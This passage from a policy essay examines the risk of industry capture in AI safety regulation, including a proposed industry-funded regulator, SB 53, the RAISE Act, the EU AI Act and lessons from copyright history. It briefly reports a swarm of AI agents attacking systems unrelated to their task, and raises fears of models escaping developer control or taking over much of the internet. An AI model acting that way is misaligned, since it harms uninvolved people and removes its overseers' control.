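Under Thomas's proposal, the government agency supervising the regulator would have to approve every new rule, partly because American courts do not allow a private body to make binding law on its own. The agency could also edit rules, punish members directly and discipline the regulator for failing to enforce them. It would have to explain its decisions, and courts could review them, so that a politically motivated agency could not simply take over the regulator.

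### Why not create an ordinary agency?

The best argument for an industry-funded body is that it could hire people who understand the models. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a hundred of them would cost $100 million a year. Companies spending hundreds of billions on data centers could easily pay that, but an ordinary federal office could not. Members could also lend staff who know how current models work, and the regulator could update its tests without waiting for Congress.

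Congress could let a government agency pay high salaries, collect industry fees and use faster procedures. Thomas concedes this but says Congress has never given an ordinary regulator all three powers, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations. The case for the FINRA model therefore depends on what Congress is willing to pass, and a Congress that took AI risk seriously enough might pass something else.

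Another advantage of Thomas's regulator is political independence. Only the board could remove a director, whereas the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

Critics object that members would be judging each other. Thomas sees this as an advantage because each company wants its rivals examined closely. That should work when a rule burdens one company more than another. It is less likely to work when a rule would burden all of them, because then every member gains from leaving it out. Members may therefore be more likely to expose a single careless developer than to raise a standard that is too low for everyone.

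A safety test can put newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose two established developers prevent misuse by training their models to refuse dangerous requests, while a startup does so by monitoring what users ask. If the test measures only refusals, the established companies pass without changing anything and the startup has to rebuild its product, even if its method is just as safe. This could happen without anyone on the drafting committee intending it, because people tend to write tests for the methods they know.

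Thomas thinks the danger of entrenchment is small because compliance would add little to the billions of dollars a frontier model already costs. At today's prices, this answers the objection about cost but not the one about the content of the tests. Public comment would let a startup object to a testing rule before it took effect, and the supervising agency could refuse to approve the rule.

*Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first voluntarily submit models for testing about 30 days before release, and this would become compulsory once the tests had proved useful. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected mainly to the plan being voluntary at first. He accepted the practical reasons for this but wanted a precise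 plan for making the system mandatory, as well as independent audits.

### What happened in finance and electricity

Members of FINRA's predecessor, which also ran the Nasdaq stock market, tolerated a practice that benefited them. In the early 1990s Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many large stocks they avoided the odd eighths. The gap between the prices at which they bought and sold was therefore at least 25 cents a share, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares might have paid $125 too much. Two finance professors exposed the practice in 1994, and the SEC responded by requiring seats for the public on the governing board.

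FINRA still draws complaints despite having a majority of public members. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than spend what it takes to comply. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. In 2022 it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". According to Kahn, the consulting firm SLCG found that FINRA restricted none in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label.

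SLCG advises law firms that specialize in securities disputes, so its clients may benefit from criticism of brokers. Bennett had inside knowledge, which makes his complaint harder to dismiss. But neither compares FINRA's handling of these firms with how a government agency would have handled them. The SEC has reviewed the model several times and concluded that its advantages outweigh its weaknesses, though the SEC depends on FINRA for work it would otherwise have to do itself.

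Both the securities industry's own regulator and the SEC missed Bernie Madoff's fraud, the SEC despite repeated tips. Thomas argues that a few AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom someone like Madoff could hide. But Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq and one of the best-known people in the business. Officials can more easily notice what companies do when there are fewer to watch, though they may be slower to suspect prominent ones.

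Google also cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid. Its standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that an Ohio utility had violated several of them. Two years later Congress made such standards mandatory, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. This supports Bengio's objection that a voluntary system needs a definite path to a binding one, preferably before a disaster occurs.

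NERC was slow to act even though membership was mandatory. In February 2011 cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas and neighboring states, and an official inquiry recommended that plants prepare better for winter. NERC issued a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and more than 200 people died. The commission approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

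Failures in the gas supply, which NERC does not regulate, contributed to the second disaster, so an earlier standard would not have prevented all of it. The federal commission could also have ordered NERC to propose a standard sooner, but it could not write one itself. For this reason, Thomas's design would let the AI regulator's supervisor write standards. That power would be useful only if the supervisor had enough expertise and will to use it.

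### How much would it resemble the Stationers' Company?

| | Stationers' Company | Regulator in Thomas's design | Body the three companies plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | Royal charter, later also Parliament | Act of Congress | Agreement among companies |
| Who runs it | Leading members of the trade | Board with an independent majority | Not announced |
| Newcomers | Had to join the guild to print | Must join and pass tests, and American ones can vote | Free to stay out |
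| What members gain | Exclusive rights in the books they register | A say in the rules and permission to coordinate | A say in early standards |
| Enforcement | Searches, seizures and fines | Audits, fines and suspension of models | Not announced |
| Government's role | Grants powers and rarely checks their use | Approves rules, hears appeals and can write its own rules | None planned |
| End date | Set by Parliament from 1662 | None | None announced |

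The Company could give a member the sole right to print a text forever. Thomas's regulator could not grant a similar monopoly on a kind of model, since any American developer that passed the tests could compete. Industry influence would therefore be less profitable than it was in the book trade, and a rule could do harm only indirectly, through a badly chosen test or threshold.

Government supervision would distinguish an AI regulator from the Stationers' Company less than it might seem. The Crown and Parliament both had authority over the Company, but they wanted its help suppressing books they considered dangerous and had little interest in what readers paid. Supervision protects the public only if the supervisor shares the public's interests and can enforce them.

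Both are in doubt for AI. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. A supervisor with that priority might well strike down a rule that kept out competitors, but would be less likely to strengthen a weak safety rule. Thomas would build the supervising agency from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that OpenAI also favors. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to lead that office because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned after about three months.

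Independent directors are a more substantial improvement, because nobody on the Company's governing body represented readers, authors or printers outside the guild. They would help most against rules that favor one developer over another, since they have no stake in which company wins. They would be less likely to prevent standards that are too low for every developer, especially if the industry could veto their appointment and supplied much of their technical advice.

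These two safeguards are probably enough to prevent anything like the Stationers' monopoly. FINRA has both, and thousands of brokerages still compete under its rules. But the safeguards probably don't guarantee strict rules, because critics call FINRA lenient and NERC took a decade to require preparations for winter. Three changes to Thomas's design would help: letting someone other than the industry approve the independent directors, paying for the standards with outside money as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, and publishing audit results once any security flaws have been fixed.

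The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September had no government supervisor. It had no legal power to keep newcomers out of the market, so for now it is much less dangerous to competition than the Company was. But Thomas expects companies that join early to shape norms that will probably last once the government formally recognizes them. The Company's register also began as a guild's private record of who owned which book, and in 1643 Parliament made it binding on everyone.

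## How much capture is there in the AI safety laws passed so far?

The industry-funded regulator is still a plan, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. Most of the drafts are public, so anyone can see what changed before a bill became law, and sometimes who wanted the change. Researchers have also studied industry influence on AI policy more generally, but their results are less conclusive.

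### What three studies can show

Wei and colleagues asked experts in their 17 interview sessions how companies influence American AI policy. The most common answer, in 15 sessions, was agenda-setting, or shaping what officials discuss and in what terms. A company might describe AI as a race with China, or publish a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then take as their starting point. Direct advocacy came up in 13 sessions, influence over academic research in 10, and selective release of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time.

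These numbers count the experts who thought a channel mattered and don't measure how much it changed any law. The sample was not random, and the interviewer showed people a table of possible channels before asking which were relevant, which may have prompted some answers. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI rules to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up.

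*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. It sorted companies' and officials' tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances. An instance is a reported tactic, such as a private meeting with a regulator or an official's move to an industry job, whether or not it changed a rule. Breaking copyright or privacy law and exaggerating what a product can do also count, so the total includes many instances that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture.

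Two researchers labeled each of the 100 articles separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. The choice of articles affected the results even more. Twenty-five came from a forum where researchers had been sharing news on the subject, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters reports.

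Birhane and colleagues say their results do not address cause and effect, though they also want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They found that the most common argument for industry-friendly policies was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by the argument that it creates red tape. Companies that wanted a licensing barrier would be unlikely to use either argument.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and describes the harms captured rules could do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarizes three of the reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. But these conditions would help a company weaken a rule as much as create a barrier to competitors, and we can't tell from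 them whether any particular law is captured.

None of these studies can show that a company caused a law to change. Comparing drafts gives stronger evidence, especially when officials explain why they made a change. Even then, a legislator may have had several reasons and stated only one.

### When a fixed cost keeps rivals out

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench incumbents because only large labs can afford them. Suppose a safety law costs every company $2 million a year for staff, testing and paperwork. A company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent.

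Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms, but whether this works depends on how they define "small". The table compares three companies: one that builds apps on other companies' models, a new lab that has trained a frontier model with investors' money but sells little, and an established frontier developer.

| Who must comply | App maker, $10 million revenue | New frontier lab, $10 million revenue | Established developer, $10 billion revenue |
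|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI company | 20% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Anyone above a compute threshold | 0 | 20% | 0.02% |
| Anyone above a compute threshold and $500 million in revenue | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

A compute threshold exempts the app maker but not the new lab. The 20 percent figure exaggerates the lab's problem, since the lab can pay from the money it has raised. If it spends $200 million a year, the law adds $2 million, or 1 percent, to its costs. A $500 million revenue threshold exempts the lab too. The company most affected is then one just above the threshold, which pays 0.4 percent of its revenue to comply.

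The revenue threshold helps protect competition, but it can also leave the public less protected. A well-funded lab could train a dangerous model before it had sold anything, and the full rules would not yet apply to it.

### California's second attempt

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, which warned that the bill's liability rules would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

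Few small companies could spend $100 million on a model, so they had little to fear from the bill directly. Their better argument was that it could hurt them indirectly, because many of them built on Meta's open-weight models, and Meta might have stopped publishing those if it could be held liable for what others did with them.

Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them, including tighter limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. That was not the industry's main complaint, so the veto is weaker evidence of capture than it would seem from the list of opponents. But his objection was a reason for a broader law, and the one he signed a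 year later was narrower.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on disclosure. In July 2025 an Assembly committee strengthened it by adding yearly audits, which would begin in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two months later, that committee listed what had since been removed from the bill, including the audits. San Francisco Public Press reported other late changes, such as a lower fine.

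| | Earlier text of SB 53 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Largest fine for a catastrophic incident | $10 million | $1 million |
| Trade secrets in safety reports | No right to redact them | Companies may redact them |
| Adjusting the law as AI changes | Attorney General could issue some regulations | A state department recommends updates each year |

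The committee said the cuts on its list would "address opposition concerns", without saying whose. Few legislatures admit this so openly, and the statement is the best evidence of industry influence on any of these laws. Most AI companies initially opposed the bill, publicly or privately, according to *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. OpenAI lobbied against such legislation in August, while Anthropic endorsed the bill after weeks of negotiating over its wording. San Francisco Public Press tried to find out more about the late changes, but officials chose to withhold records of direct communication with Wiener or his staff that they could have released. Wiener said he could not recall key details.

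Only some of the changes favored the biggest companies. Raising the revenue threshold exempted developers earning between $100 million and $500 million from the main duties, and an incumbent that wanted a barrier to competition would want the law to burden those rivals. The lower fine helped the biggest companies. At $1 million, it is half the yearly cost of compliance in the example above, so a company expecting one fine a year would save money by breaking the law. It might still comply to protect its reputation, or because several violations could bring several fines.

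The law may also have placed little new burden on the leading developers. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented it as putting the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. This is the advantage that the former congressional staffer described, but the revenue threshold limits it, because the competitors that have to catch up are other very large companies. Smaller frontier developers have only lighter duties, such as publishing basic reports on their models.

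Making promises binding still has some value, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor moves ahead. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) adds that disclosure produces evidence lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

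Two people who contributed to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to frontier developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. One of Wei's interviewees predicted in early 2024 that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Such moves give future advisers a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, though they don't show that the earlier advice was biased.

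Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this gap a mistake. Most of the statute's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not be reportable.

California has continued to act on AI safety. On November 15, 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). Around the start of December, he and a state senator introduced a bill to strengthen the rules and set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*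 (2026)).

SB 53 therefore looks like a law that the industry weakened rather than one it used to exclude rivals. Companies pushed for a weaker law and got one, but Californians still have more protection than they had before it passed. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, that would be weak capture at most. Whether it counts even as that depends on how much protection the lost provisions would have added, and one of them, the audit requirement, would not have taken effect until 2030.

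### New York starts from California's text

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Unlike California's SB 53, it barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer counted as large if its computing costs had passed $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million across all its frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In September, San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's.

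The bill had not yet reached the governor, Kathy Hochul. In December she proposed replacing its whole text with an almost exact copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) reported that legislators at first would not accept such a large cut, but later negotiated a stronger version than she had offered. Hochul signed the Act on December 19, and the legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026.

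The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not ban the release of dangerous models. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's do. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's law also created an oversight office that can write further rules. Large developers have to file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither the California law nor earlier versions of the bill included this requirement.

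*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the reductions to pressure from the technology industry. That is plausible, but no official document confirms it as the California committee's analysis did. Hochul also had a respectable reason to copy SB 53, because complying with two matching laws costs companies less than complying with two different ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* mentions this benefit. The text Hochul copied already contained the concessions the industry had obtained in California, so the industry did not have to win every argument again in New York.

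The evidence again suggests that the Act was weakened. A new lab that had spent $150 million on its models but earned little would have counted as a large developer under the original Act but does not under the final version. The largest companies must also pay for their regulator, which burdens incumbents rather than new entrants. Nobody can yet judge how strictly New York will enforce the law, because it does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026)).

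### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, focused on specific uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy responded that these developers should instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

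France wanted to protect Mistral, a French AI startup. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Wei's interviewees also described efforts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold for the strictest duties. In 2023, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with the industry. However, Mistral was a challenger to the American companies, so its lobbying is not an example of incumbents shutting out newcomers.

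*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model of two companies, one that develops a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular purpose. If a weak safety standard applies mainly to the second company, the two may invest less in safety than they would with no regulation. The developer can leave more of the safety work to its customer, and a low standard does not require the customer to make up the difference. This result is theoretical, and there is little real AI regulation to test it against. But it shows how a weakened law could meet Carpenter and Moss's threshold for strong capture by leaving the public worse off than no law would.

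The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoided this by keeping duties for model developers instead of adopting the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had asked for. All developers have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, generally also have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents.

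A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Birhane and colleagues repeat a criticism that successive drafts weakened the Code until protections for human rights became optional. Companies took part in the drafting, but independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired it, and hundreds of other participants commented. Most frontier developers signed the Code, though Meta refused. According to Transformer, signatories must write safety frameworks but need not publish them in full, so the Code requires less disclosure than SB 53.

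The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining companies for breaking them. The rules for high-risk uses may be delayed. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed postponing most of these rules by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The standards were late, but a delay would also suit companies that just wanted more time.

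The evidence from Europe is mixed. The Code's treatment of human rights and the proposed delay suggest the rules are being weakened, but the duties on model developers survived strong opposition. The Act is also more likely than the two American laws to exclude rivals, because it has no general revenue exemption. A small lab that trains a model above the threshold faces the strictest duties however little it earns, like the new lab in the second row of the earlier table. There is little sign that incumbents designed it that way, since the reported lobbying was for a higher threshold, which would have exempted more companies. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

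### Replacing state laws with a federal one

Companies that lose a fight over a state law can try to get Congress to override it. In July 2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, 2025). Microsoft and Meta had wanted the moratorium, and Anthropic had not. Republicans tried again in November, without success (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). President Trump, who cannot repeal state laws himself, then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

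The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI rules and would not have put comparable federal rules in their place. It is the clearest attempt to weaken AI rules in American policy, and it failed.

Later proposals offered something in return. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for only three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A Senate draft that September went much further. It would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill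 would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Preemption would therefore not always weaken the rules. A federal power to block a release is stricter than anything in SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, if officials are willing to use it. A company that supported the Senate draft would be asking for something very different from one that supported the moratorium, even if both complained about a "patchwork" of state laws.

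That complaint has some merit when state laws differ substantially. If each of the fifty states had its own rules and each set cost $2 million a year to follow, the total would be $100 million, which is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion but 20 percent for one earning $500 million. Such a patchwork could favor the largest companies even if every state exempted companies below a revenue threshold. So far, state frontier safety laws differ little. New York mostly copied California, and Illinois followed a similar model, so a company that complies with one of these laws has already done much of what the others require. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the proposals to override them.

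## Which warning signs carry over from copyright to AI safety rules?

It will take years to learn whether the new AI safety laws prevent any harm, and Congress may pass others before then. Copyright's longer history suggests what to watch for in the meantime. But publishers and studios sought property rights, while most AI safety rules impose duties, so copyright is a poor guide to some of those rules.

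### Where the comparison fails

A longer copyright term earns its owner money directly, but a company that asks for mandatory testing gains only if the requirement costs its rivals more, heads off a stricter rule or reassures customers. Asking for mandatory testing is therefore weaker evidence of self-interest than asking for a longer copyright term. The company would also have to obey the rule, which is reassuring if the rule requires something the company would not otherwise have done.

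Some AI proposals would create rights that resemble property. A licence to train frontier models is worth money to whoever holds it, and so is permission to make agreements that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. Copyright is a better guide to these proposals than to a duty to report incidents.

The two fields also differ in who gets hurt, since a dangerous AI model can harm people who have never used it. In his September essay, Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

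If he is even partly right, rejecting a good rule could be a much worse mistake than accepting a captured one. Suppose p is the probability that industry has captured a proposed rule, C is the harm to the public from accepting a captured rule, and B is the harm from rejecting a sound one. Rejection is the better choice only if pC is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently, if p is greater than B/(B + C). For a retroactive copyright extension, B is close to zero because the books already exist, so even a modest suspicion of capture is enough to justify rejection. If B is nine times C, lawmakers should reject the rule only if they are more than 90 percent sure that it is captured.

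This argument has two weaknesses. First, lawmakers can usually amend a rule instead of rejecting it, which lets them keep most of B while reducing C. Second, a company asking for a rule has more reason to exaggerate B than any other number in the argument. In 1643 the Stationers' Company also warned Parliament about a danger to everyone, the spread of heresy. Evidence about AI risks is therefore worth more when it comes from a source that does not sell AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

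Copyright history is also little help in spotting rules that are too weak. Publishers, studios and record companies nearly always wanted more protection, so the obvious warning sign was a law that went too far. In AI, most of the known political money supports lighter rules, and SB 53, California's disclosure law, lost its audit requirement before it reached the governor. Someone who looked only for barriers to entry would have missed that change. Each warning sign from copyright therefore needs checking for both problems, because companies can write a law's text to keep rivals out or to remove a duty from the law.

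### A study of the printing press

The closest scholarly precedent for this comparison is Ali Ekber Cinar's *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), which examines how English law responded to printing from the late fifteenth century to the early eighteenth. Cinar follows the French historian Fernand Braudel in studying slow changes over long periods rather than single events.

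Cinar finds that the authorities supported printing at first and then restricted it more and more, that rules emerged from the dealings of competing interest groups, that economic power shaped the results, and that lawmakers corrected bad rules only after the side effects had become disruptive. He concludes that a group needed both money and a direct stake in printing to influence the rules, and that it took a variety of groups to prevent problems such as monopoly and censorship. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025), he argues that "today's tech giants" influence AI regulation in a similar way and that a broad range of people should take part in it.

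The conclusion about money and a direct stake fits later events well. Alexander Donaldson, who beat the London booksellers in 1774, was a wealthy printer with a business to protect, and readers had nobody comparable to speak for them. In 2012, users' opposition to the Stop Online Piracy Act depended on internet companies to organize it.

The conclusion that variety prevented monopoly is harder to support from one technology in one country. A historian would need to compare places where many groups had a say with places where few did. England's Crown, bishops and printers all took part in regulating the press while the Stationers' Company had its monopoly. More than a hundred people sat on the panel that prepared the 1976 Copyright Act, and none of them represented readers in general. The number of groups taking part probably matters less than whether a bad rule would harm any of them.

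The most worrying pattern for AI is that copyright rules were corrected only after disruption. England could tolerate a book monopoly for decades and then end it. Waiting for an AI disaster before fixing the rules may do far more harm.

### Signs in who takes part

Seven warning signs recur in the history of copyright. Each can also appear in a good rule, so finding one is a reason to investigate.

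One warning sign is that the people a rule is supposed to help have no part in writing it, or object to the result. Congress passed several copyright laws in the name of artists, but gave performers no hearing before it changed the law on sound recordings in 1999. The equivalent in AI would be a safety rule that companies and officials agreed on without independent safety researchers or anyone representing the public.

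People are often absent from the debate over a technical bill simply because most have no time to follow it. Those who do object may not be typical. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the consumers suing over the AI slowdown think it could harm paying subscribers. Subscribers want better models soon, but they would also suffer in a disaster, and four plaintiffs seeking triple damages cannot speak for all of them. Stan notes that their complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. A better sign is whether groups that wanted a rule before the companies did still support the final text.

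Another warning sign is that incumbents write the law themselves, as the copyright industries did for much of the 1976 Act. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government therefore could not block a model that was likely to cause $900 million in damage but hurt nobody.

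The draft would also override some state laws. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Karpf had already criticized a similar plan by Amodei to have evaluators work inside the company. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until both firms collapsed.

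Anthropic has a reasonable answer. Its spokesperson said the draft contained policies the company had advocated openly since June, and legislators often need help from people who understand the technology. The draft would also create an explicit federal power to block a model, which Congress has never granted. But a precise limit on that power might protect Anthropic from improvised orders like the one that made it disable Fable 5. A useful test will be to compare Anthropic's draft with whatever Congress passes and see whether anyone without a commercial interest changed it. Having a government official write the bill is not enough of a safeguard, since Barbara Ringer of the Copyright Office wrote most of the 1976 Act and the industries still decided much of what it contained.

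It is also a warning sign if competitors control who may enter the market. The Stationers' Company did so openly, by barring outsiders from printing. In AI, established developers might write the tests that a newcomer has to pass, or large cloud companies might agree on whose models to host. An expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The innocent explanation is that competitors may be the only people able to judge a newcomer's model, and that some newcomers are careless. One can test this explanation by checking whether a rejected company can appeal to someone who doesn't compete with it, and whether newcomers with unusual but safe methods get through.

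A rule can have the same effect without any committee. Many authors and publishers want AI companies to buy licences for the works they use in training. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson raised the possibility that such a requirement would keep new companies out, since incumbents would be happy to have "the ladder pulled up behind them" (Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, a conference talk). Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, explain that Google and Meta can already train on what their users post, and Google has scanned 40 million books, while a startup would have to buy or copy everything.

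Authors might gain little in return. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator became famous, and it had trained the model on more than 2 billion images. Carrier and Slater calculate that if the company had given its entire value to the artists, each image would have earned a one-time payment of 50 cents. This suggests that a licensing rule made in authors' name could do more for the largest companies on both sides than for authors, though it does not settle whether training without permission is fair to them.

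### Signs in what a rule gives and how people argue for it

Retroactive copyright extensions rewarded existing owners for works they had already made. An AI rule would resemble them if it benefited established companies without changing what they did, such as by exempting models already on sale from new tests or protecting developers from lawsuits over past conduct. A law that required only what the leading companies already do could also help them by making their current practices look sufficient. Karpf accuses Amodei of wanting this kind of law, and Anthropic did begin working with embedded evaluators before Amodei proposed that Congress require them.

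Requiring companies to keep their existing safety practices has a stronger innocent explanation than extending copyright on existing works did. A later extension could not lead George Gershwin to write more songs in the 1920s, but a law can stop a company from dropping a safety practice the way Anthropic dropped one guarantee. Such a duty may therefore matter a great deal even if it changes nothing on the day it takes effect, depending on whether the company would otherwise drop the practice once that became profitable.

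Copyright owners also cited one jurisdiction's copyright term to argue for a longer one elsewhere, as American songwriters and then European record companies did. AI laws spread by imitation too. New York copied most of SB 53, and Politico found that Anthropic's federal draft used language similar to that of California's laws. Imitation nearly always lengthened copyright terms, but in AI it can also spread a weakened rule from one state to another. A federal law that overrides state laws could then prevent any state from passing a stricter one.

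Companies save money when laws match, and legislators can sensibly learn from each other. But copying a law is a ratchet rather than learning if nobody first asked how the original had worked.

Incumbents sometimes change their justification for the same request. At different times, London's booksellers argued for the exclusive right to print their books as a way to suppress heresy, encourage learning and raise revenue for the king. An AI company would be doing something similar if it said it needed the same exemption to compete with China one year, to protect startups the next and to prevent disasters the year after.

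Reasons can also change because the facts change. Amodei argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, since the models of the time could not act independently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, but that current models are worth the extra time. His request changed along with his reasons, from disclosure to testing and a slower pace, while the booksellers' request stayed the same.

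The last sign is that nobody offers evidence that the rule will work. Samuelson recalls that David Ladd, who ran the US Copyright Office in 1982, called the idea that copyright owners should have to prove harm an "assault weapon". That year Jack Valenti, the film industry's lobbyist, compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler, a serial killer. The Supreme Court later allowed people to record television programs to watch at another time, and home video eventually earned studios more than cinemas did, as Carrier and Slater point out.

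Copyright owners did not always get what they wanted from the laws they won. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress put a levy on digital tape recorders to compensate copyright owners for home copying. Computer makers had lobbied to exclude hard drives, and people were soon copying music on computers instead. Carrier and Slater give another example, the European Union's special protection for databases, which did not produce the promised investment in new databases.

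An AI rule might similarly depend on a test that nobody has shown to predict dangerous behavior, or on a compute threshold that developers can get around with better training methods. But it is unreasonable to demand proof that a rule prevents catastrophes when none has happened. Video recorders threatened an industry's income, so people could safely wait to see how much damage they did. Supporters of an AI rule can at least test parts of it. They could plant known flaws in a model and see whether evaluators find them, or check whether companies report incidents that outsiders already know about. It also helps if they say in advance what result would persuade them that the rule had failed.

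### Why an accusation is not evidence

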